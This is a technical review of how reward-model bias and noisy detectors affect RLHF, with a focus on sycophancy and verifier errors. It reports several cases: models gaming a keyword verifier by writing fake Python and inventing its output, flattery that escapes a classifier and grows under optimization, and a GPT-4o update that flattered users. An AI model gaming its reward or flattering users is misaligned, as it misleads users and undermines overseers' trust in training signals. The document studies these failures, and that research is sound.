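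Errors that depend on the text are more harmful, because they change the direction. Suppose the hidden representation has two uncorrelated parts with equal variance, one for flattery and one for warmth, and the reward model gives one point per unit of flattery and nothing for warmth. If the classifier often mistakes warmth for flattery, its flags might covary with warmth 30% as strongly as they do with flattery. A full-strength edit then reduces the flattery bonus from 1 to 0.08 points per unit but introduces a new bias, a penalty of 0.28 points per unit of warmth. BIASREDUCER probably makes errors of this kind, because its encoder uses the same hidden representation as the reward layer.

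### Training the reward model to ignore the attribute

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) corrects the reward model during training with a method called DIR. A small classifier is trained to predict, from the reward model's hidden representations, which of two responses has more of the biasing attribute. The reward model is trained to predict raters' choices while giving this classifier as little information as possible. The penalty for giving it information is based on mutual information, a measure of dependence that also captures non-linear relationships.

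The length label records only which response is longer, so it is always correct. Even so, the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 with standard training to 0.468 with DIR, the lowest of all the methods tested. This left about 88% of the correlation. In two later experiments with different training data, DIR left 87 to 88%. When Li and colleagues added a second penalty, for flattery, 91 to 92% remained.

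Part of the reason may be that the label is coarse. If differences in length are normally distributed, the squared correlation between the difference and a label marking which response is longer is 0.64, the same as the φ² of a 90% accurate classifier at 50% prevalence. DIR does not regress the reward on the label, so the formula does not give its residual bias, but even a perfectly accurate label can omit much information. The penalty also competes with the goal of predicting raters' choices, so training may stop well short of independence.

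It is also unclear how much of the original correlation was bias. In the training data, the preferred responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens versus 707, including the prompt). Li and colleagues conclude that standard training can make a reward model favour length even when the preferred responses in the data are not longer. But longer responses in the test may have been better in some respects, or may have answered prompts that tend to get higher scores.

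DIR did much better on a formatting bias that the researchers had planted. They added training pairs in which both versions had the same text, and always marked the version with bold type or a list as better. After standard training, the reward model preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. With DIR, it preferred them 51.2% and 52.0% of the time, where 50% means no preference. Deleting the planted pairs worked about as well on this test (49.0% and 52.5%), but it lowered accuracy by roughly four to eight percentage points in each category of RewardBench.

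For flattery, Li and colleagues added the words "Yes, you are right." to one response in some training pairs. They then tested the reward model with the phrase added to the worse response. Accuracy should fall if the model rewards the phrase and rise if it has learned to penalize it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase.

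| How often the phrase was on the preferred response | Standard training | DIR |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +8.4 | +4.2 |
| 50% | −1.0 | +4.1 |
| 70% | −6.7 | −1.0 |

DIR removed most of a learned bias toward the phrase but only half of a learned bias against it. DIR seems to have created a bias against the phrase when the phrase carried no information about which response was better. The reported overall accuracies are close to averages of the accuracies in the two conditions, weighted by the share of pairs with the phrase, which suggests that each condition used different test pairs. Some of these changes may therefore be due to chance.

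### A correction that needs no labels

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, train a reward model without specifying which attributes it should ignore. Their method, CausalRM, splits the model's hidden representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second network learns to predict raters' choices from the other part, and training changes the representation to make this harder. The aim is to put everything relevant to the reward in the first part and leave features such as length in the second.

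To measure length bias, the researchers sorted the preferred solutions to mathematics problems into bins by length and calculated the average normalized reward in each bin. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the method of Wang and colleagues, which enforces independence from length, and 0.12 for ODIN, which trains a separate output for length and then discards it. ODIN and the Wang method used the exact length of each response, while CausalRM had no length labels. Preferred solutions in this kind of data are correct, so differences in quality probably explain little of the variation between bins, though longer solutions may belong to harder problems.

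Removing the second network from CausalRM increased the variation across length bins from 0.03 to 0.13, so the network does seem to help. It is not obvious why. Training removes anything that predicts raters' choices from the discarded part, and a spurious attribute that raters like does predict their choices, so one would expect the attribute to end up in the part that determines the reward.

Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. They call this a test of sycophancy, although the phrase is not flattering. They then tested the models on new pairs in which 30% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones began with the phrase. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points with standard training and by 1.7 with CausalRM. CausalRM therefore left about 15% of the accuracy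 loss, as did DIR in the last row of the table above.

Both planted phrases have the same wording every time, so the reward model can easily separate them from the rest of the text. Real flattery varies much more and often appears in the same sentences as useful feedback. DIR's results for natural length and planted formatting suggest that success with planted attributes may not carry over to natural ones.

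### When bias-free features are recoverable

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about when a developer can separate spurious features from other features. It assumes that a prompt and response reflect hidden variables, which might include accuracy, tone and length.

The first theorem applies if the developer has a surrogate, a recorded variable that represents the spurious attribute and can be as simple as yes or no. Hidden variables that are independent of the surrogate count as bias-free, and the others count as spurious. The two main conditions are that the text fully determines the hidden variables and that any event that depends on a spurious variable is more likely at one value of the surrogate than at another. The developer can then recover the bias-free variables as a group, which means learning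 a representation that contains exactly the same information, though perhaps in a different form.

The proof is by contradiction. The developer trains the new representation to be independent of the surrogate, so any event defined by the representation has the same probability whatever the surrogate's value. If the representation still depended on a spurious variable, one of these events would depend on that variable too. By the second condition, its probability would then change with the surrogate, which contradicts their independence.

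The guarantee depends on this definition of "bias-free". If good answers flatter more often than poor ones, quality is not independent of flattery, so quality counts as spurious and the method discards it. Wang and colleagues' independence requirement has the same drawback.

The second theorem requires several raters instead of a surrogate, and the developer must know who gave each rating. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. If the raters' weights and the responses vary enough, the developer can recover the variables that influence all the raters. The weights must vary in at least as many independent ways as there are hidden variables, so a model with 50 hidden variables would need at least 50 raters.

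The shared variables are the bias-free ones only under two further assumptions, that every bias-free variable matters to every rater and that no spurious variable influences all of them. If every rater likes longer answers at least a little, the method treats length as part of quality. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious variable shared by all raters would be indistinguishable from a bias-free one. This is a serious limitation for length and flattery, since both may appeal at least slightly to almost everyone.

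The experiments test only the version with a surrogate. In simulated data, the learned representation and the true bias-free variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. In a flattery test, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." so that it usually appeared in preferred responses, then varied how often it appeared in them in the test data. The lowest accuracy across these tests was 63% for their method, 54% for Wang and colleagues' method and 47% for standard training.

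Another test used shoe reviews. In the training data, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The average bias score was 0.42 when the reward model used all the learned variables and 0.15 when it used only those the method had learned as bias-free, so about 36% of the bias remained. In the flattery test, the researchers knew exactly which responses contained the phrase, and they did not test a noisy surrogate in any experiment.

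Random errors in the surrogate would not invalidate the first theorem. For any value of the learned representation, the probability of a flag is (1 − specificity) plus J times the probability of the true attribute, where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the flag is independent of the representation, the true attribute must be too, unless J is zero. The condition about probabilities also holds, because random errors shrink the differences without eliminating them.

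In practice, random errors weaken the penalty that pushes the representation towards independence. In Ng and colleagues' method, the penalty shrinks by a factor of J² for a yes-or-no surrogate, so it is 64% as strong when sensitivity and specificity are 90%. DIR's penalty shrinks by a factor of roughly φ² when the dependence is weak, so it loses more strength when the attribute is rare. A developer could compensate by increasing the penalty weight, but would have to know that this was necessary. A larger weight would not help if the errors depended on the text. If warm answers were more often falsely flagged as flattery, warmth would no longer be independent of the surrogate, so the method would discard it along with flattery.

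### Confounding by the user's objective

In the experiments so far, the unwanted attribute is a property of the response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied confounding by the user's objective. They used preference data in which some users judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and varied how strongly a user's objective correlated with the type of prompt. If nearly everyone who asks about a dangerous subject judges by harmlessness, the data contain few examples of how users who judge by helpfulness would rate the answers.

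As the correlation between prompt and objective increased, standard reward models generalized worse to rare combinations of the two. A model with a separate output for each objective, trained so that its shared representation did not reveal the objective, was more robust. The experiment varied the strength of the confounding, but the objective was known throughout.

A developer would usually have to infer users' objectives, and under the formula for linear regression, errors in those inferences do more harm when the correlation is strong. If the two objectives are equally common and the inferred labels are 90% accurate, adjusting for them leaves roughly 75% of the confounding at a correlation of 0.9, about twice the share left at a correlation near zero. A correction therefore needs the most accurate labels when the correlation is strong, which is also when it is most necessary.

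### Measuring the remaining bias by rewriting twice

Most of these experiments measure bias indirectly, through accuracy or the correlation between an attribute and the reward. A more direct test is to change only the attribute and see how much the reward changes. RATE, which Reber and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by using a language model to rewrite the response.

A single rewrite is not enough, because the language model changes other things too. Suppose flattery adds one point of reward, and the language model also fixes typos whenever it rewrites a response, and these corrections add 0.3 points. Removing flattery from a response then lowers the reward by only 0.7 points, while adding flattery to a response that had none raises it by 1.3.

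RATE solves this by rewriting the response a second time to restore the original attribute. The language model first removes the flattery and then puts it back. Both rewrites have the typing errors fixed, so their rewards differ by one point. For a response without flattery, the language model first adds it and then removes it.

Classifier errors have little effect here. If the classifier wrongly flags a response, the language model tries to remove flattery that is not there, then adds some, so the comparison is still between a version without flattery and a version with it. The error changes only which group of responses the result describes, which matters if the flattery bonus differs between groups.

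The developer has to trust the language model that rewrites the responses, because its unintended changes cancel only if they are the same in both versions. If the language model writes more warmly whenever it adds flattery, RATE attributes the reward for warmth to flattery. The language model may also produce cruder or subtler flattery than the original responses contained. People could check a sample of the rewrites for both problems.

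Running RATE on a reward model before and after a correction would measure the share of the bonus that remains. For DIR, it could show how much of the 0.468 correlation comes from length itself and how much from other differences between long and short responses.

### An experiment with deliberately wrong labels

Landeiro and Culotta changed gender labels at random and measured how much of the benefit of adjustment was lost. An equivalent experiment for reward models would start by planting an attribute, so that the researchers know its true labels. They could add varied flattering sentences, written by several people, to responses of known quality, and make the raters' choices favour flattery by a fixed amount.

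Researchers would then give the correction method labels with a known error rate. Five levels of sensitivity and specificity, from 100% down to 60%, would cover the range of most published classifiers. The experiment would need at least two prevalences, such as 10% and 50%, because the formula predicts very different results for them. It would also need to compare random errors with errors concentrated in warm or well-written responses, keeping overall sensitivity and specificity the same. In a further version, flattery would be correlated with quality.

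The main outcome would be the average difference in reward between matched responses with and without the flattering sentence, divided by the same difference before the correction. If the differences have a standard deviation of one point, 1,000 pairs would give a standard error of about 0.03 points for the average difference. The researchers should also measure the reward for quality and for warmth, since a correction can remove the reward for flattery by penalizing something else.

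In theory, if flattery labels are 90% accurate with random errors, and flattery is uncorrelated with quality, subtracting a fitted slope should leave 36% of the average bonus for flattery when 50% of responses are flattering and 61% when 10% are. Editing along a direction should leave almost none in either case. Penalties during training should leave an amount that depends on the penalty weight and grows as the labels get worse. If the label errors depend on warmth, all three corrections should also change the reward for warmth.

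Five levels of accuracy, two prevalences and two types of error make 20 conditions, or 60 training runs with three repetitions each. Yang and colleagues needed about four hours to train a dialogue reward model on a machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, the 60 runs would take ten days for each method that corrects the reward model during training. Subtraction and edits to the last layer would take much less computing time, because researchers can reuse the same trained model with many sets of wrong labels.

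## Experiments on training against an imperfect reward

Training on a corrected reward changes the model's responses, whereas adjusting for smoking in an epidemiological study does not change how much anyone smokes. Responses that score well after the correction become more common, and flattering responses that the classifier misses score especially well. The prevalence of flattery therefore changes during training, and so do the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. The closest parallel in epidemiology is the Italian maternity units, which had a financial reason to change what they recorded.

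### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Suppose 30% of a policy's responses flatter the user and the classifier misses a tenth of those. After the correction, 3% of all responses still receive the full flattery bonus. If the developer generates 64 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the batch contains at least one missed response 86% of the time (1 − 0.97⁶⁴). If the classifier caught 99% of the flattering responses, this would still happen 17% of the time.

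A missed response wins only if its bonus γ exceeds the best competing response's lead in quality, which depends on how much quality varies. Suppose quality is normally distributed and unrelated to flattery, specificity is also 90%, and the developer subtracts the true bonus from every flagged response. About 58 of the 64 responses are then scored correctly, and the best of these is typically 2.3 standard deviations above average quality. A missed response of average quality needs a bonus larger than that to win, but an above-average one can win with less.

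The table shows how often the selected response flatters. Without any selection, the figure would be 30%.

| Bonus, in standard deviations of quality | No correction | With correction | Winner is a missed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 36% | 9% |
| 1 | 82% | 43% | 19% |
| 2 | 99% | 66% | 51% |
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 75% |

In every row, the correction leaves 20% of the average reward gap between flattering and other responses. But the share of the increase in flattery that it prevents falls as the bonus grows, from about four fifths at half a standard deviation to a quarter at three standard deviations.

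Larger batches favour the missed responses. Among 1,000 responses, the best of about 30 missed ones is typically 2.0 standard deviations above average, and the best of about 900 correctly scored ones is 3.2 above. A bonus of 1.2 standard deviations is enough for the best missed response to match the best correctly scored one.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

Fine-tuning has a similar effect. In the idealized version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βR), where R is the reward and β is the strength of optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when responses that agree with it have a higher average value of e^(βR) than responses that correct it.

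If β is small, this condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. If β is large, a few responses with very high rewards can determine whether it holds. Suppose every agreeing response earns 1 point, while one in twenty correcting responses earns 5 points and the rest earn 0. Agreeing responses earn more on average (1 point against 0.25), so weak optimization increases agreement. At β = 1, however, the averages of e^(βR) are 2.7 for agreement and 8.4 for correction, so agreement becomes less common.

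Choosing the best of N responses also favours the top of the score distribution. It multiplies a response's probability by N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of responses that score no higher. When N is 64, a response at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile less than a tenth as likely.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses predicts whether selecting for reward makes agreement more or less common. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had one model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, and compared the average rewards of the two groups. They then selected the highest-reward response out of N from a different model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where agreeing responses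 had scored higher on average, and less common on the others.

The same averages determine λ, their penalty for agreeing with a false belief. If m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βR) for agreeing and correcting responses, the penalty is

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this is negative. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the original one, the resulting policy is the closest to what training would have produced without the penalty. Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction in training. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

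To apply the correction, a developer needs to know whether each response agrees with the user and whether the user's belief is false. Mistaking a true belief for a false one can penalize correct answers. The developer also needs the averages m₁ and m₀, and misclassified responses distort both. Shapira and colleagues expect a detector's errors to change during training and warn that optimization may exploit systematic errors.

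### How detector errors grow during training

Their formula can be used to calculate the effect of a noisy detector. This example uses the same policy, with 30% flattery, and a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It again assumes that flattery is unrelated to quality. With perfect labels, λ equals γ and flattery stays at 30%.

With imperfect labels, the result depends on whether the classifier errs at random each time it labels a response or always gives the same response the same label. The policy cannot exploit random errors. The table shows the share of responses that flatter after training when the developer subtracts γ from the reward for each flag.

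| β × γ | No correction | Random errors | Repeatable errors | Sensitivity after training, repeatable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 34% | 35% | 77% |
| 3 | 90% | 44% | 58% | 31% |
| 5 | 98% | 54% | 88% | 6% |

Training also makes false flags rarer, so specificity rises, to over 99% in the second row. A developer who checked only for false flags would think the classifier had improved.

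Even a penalty large enough to eliminate every flagged response cannot stop flattery from increasing when e^(βγ) exceeds the classifier's specificity divided by the share of flattering responses it misses. Here that ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the limit on βγ is about 2.2. When βγ is 3, 49% of the remaining responses are flattering even with such a penalty. Raising sensitivity and specificity to 99% raises the limit to 4.6.

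These figures assume that training reaches the theoretical optimum, which requires the policy to find every kind of response that escapes the classifier. Real training explores less and may stop earlier. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, labeled preference data with a lie detector and found that the outcome of training depended partly on the detector's true positive rate (sensitivity).

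### Why learning reverses when J is zero

Researchers have studied noisy rewards most closely in tasks with checkable answers. In these tasks, a verifier, such as a set of tests for a computer program, accepts or rejects each answer, and that result alone determines the reward. *Rate or Fate?* derives how random verifier errors affect a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

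Let p be the share of answers that are wrong. A verifier's sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If an accepted answer earns 1 point and a rejected one earns 0, right answers earn on average J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 points more than wrong ones. The training method then divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the difference becomes J/σ.

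Each update changes the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to −p(1 − p)J/σ. A small change in the log-odds changes p itself by p(1 − p) times as much. With η as the learning rate, this gives

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Every factor except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative. If J is 0, the verdicts don't push training toward either right or wrong answers.

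The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its results afterwards, averaged over five runs.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
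| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The paper also predicts that noise with a positive J only slows training, so noisy runs should eventually reach the same accuracy as clean ones. The runs were too short to confirm this, because they ended after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still less accurate.

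The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because σ differs. When a model gets 87% of its answers wrong, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers produces a large spread of rewards unrelated to correctness. The spread is much smaller for a verifier whose only error is rejecting right answers. By the equation, the model initially learns about 2.3 times as fast with the second verifier. The paper instead links the difference to long-run rates of convergence, but those rates are faster for the verifier that never rejects a right answer, which did worse.

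### When errors depend on the answer

*Rate or Fate?* kept the error rates fixed during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made the verifier's errors depend on the content of the answer, so the rates could change. They trained two language models on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly, and added one kind of error at a time.

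Rejecting correct answers that used a common formatting symbol only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the symbol. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, and accuracy stopped improving.

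Two other verifiers each accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below its normal maximum. When it was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models began to write imitation Python code and invent its output.

Neither word-based verifier rejects correct answers, so J is 1 minus the share of wrong answers accepted and cannot be negative. The collapse with "python" therefore contradicts the rule that a positive J leads to learning. The rule assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it works step by step and 5% of the time when it imitates Python. If the verifier accepts every answer containing the word "python", imitating Python always earns the reward, while working step by step earns it only 60% of the time. Training then favours the worse approach,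 even though right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues observed a complete collapse even though the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers. In another comparison, a verifier whose errors were asymmetric around the correct answer caused a collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

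### A test suite with real gaps

Egashira and colleagues designed their verifier's errors, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of programming problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem.

Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems with each set of tests, for 400 steps and with five random seeds. Before seeing any results, Zhang registered the main analysis and a maximum acceptable accuracy loss of 1.5 percentage points. Zhang used the additional tests to judge whether programs were correct on 292 new problems.

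The model trained with the additional tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the new problems than the model trained with the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). But the original tests made training look more successful than it was, since the average reward was 8.37 points higher with them.

The error rate also stayed stable. Programs that failed the additional tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Two other small models showed no growth even after 800 steps, though one of those experiments had little statistical power to detect it. The untrained models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong programs, so Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

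These results fit the theory of *Rate or Fate?*. If the additional tests are always right, the reported pass rates imply that the original tests accepted roughly 18% of wrong programs and nearly all correct ones, so J would be about 0.8. The true J may be higher, because some of the additional tests were faulty. A manual audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests confirmed that only 48% were wrong.

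The contrast with Egashira and colleagues probably arises because some errors are easier for a model to exploit than others. Once a model learns a keyword, it can use it on every problem, whereas a gap in the tests for one MBPP problem usually helps only with that problem. A flattery classifier's blind spots are probably more like the keyword, since a style of compliment it misses would work on almost any prompt. Zhang's findings also come from small models and short tasks, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

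Random errors seem to do less harm than errors that repeat. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) randomizes the verifier's errors anew each time a model is given a problem, and Zhang cites it as evidence that training tolerates up to 15% of such noise with little harm. The paper acknowledges that its controlled experiments do not represent a verifier with persistent blind spots.

### Why a positive J is not enough for a correction

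A verifier with a J of 0.3 still improved the model's programming, but a flattery classifier with the same J would leave 70% of the average flattery bonus in place. They differ because the verifier's output is the whole reward. Random errors shrink the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers, but no other part of the reward favors wrong answers, so more training can make up for the weaker signal.

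A flattery classifier has to cancel the bonus that the reward model already gives flattery. Unless J is 1, subtracting γ per flag leaves part of that bonus, so further training increases flattery. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation does not help, since it scales the flattery bonus and the reward for quality by the same factor.

If the errors are random, subtracting γ/J per flag cancels the average bonus, but only while J is up to date. A developer who measured a J of 0.8 before training would subtract 1.25γ per flag. If sensitivity has since fallen to 31%, as in the second row of the earlier table, J is about 0.3 and the correction leaves 62% of the bonus.

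*Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. It also reports that corrections for verifier noise work when the errors depend only on whether an answer is right, but fail when the errors depend on the question.

### Sycophancy scores in OpenAI's training

OpenAI has described two cases in which changes to the reward affected sycophancy in a released model. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

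OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In the reward equation, a new signal that favours agreement increases γ, so a penalty large enough for the old reward can be too small for the new one.

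OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model, but no deployment evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

For GPT-5, OpenAI used a sycophancy score directly as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent in the main model's responses than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less prevalent for paying users.

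The system card's section on sycophancy gives no error rates for the scorer and does not specify whether the same scorer produced both the training reward and the later measurements. If it did, some of the measured improvement could reflect a shift toward sycophancy that the scorer misses. Assuming few false flags, a measured fall of 69% would be a true fall of 53% if the scorer's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, and of only 10% if it fell to 31%. False flags would hide part of any real improvement, because they add a similar amount to both models' measured rates. To distinguish these cases, OpenAI would need human labels for a random sample of responses from both models.
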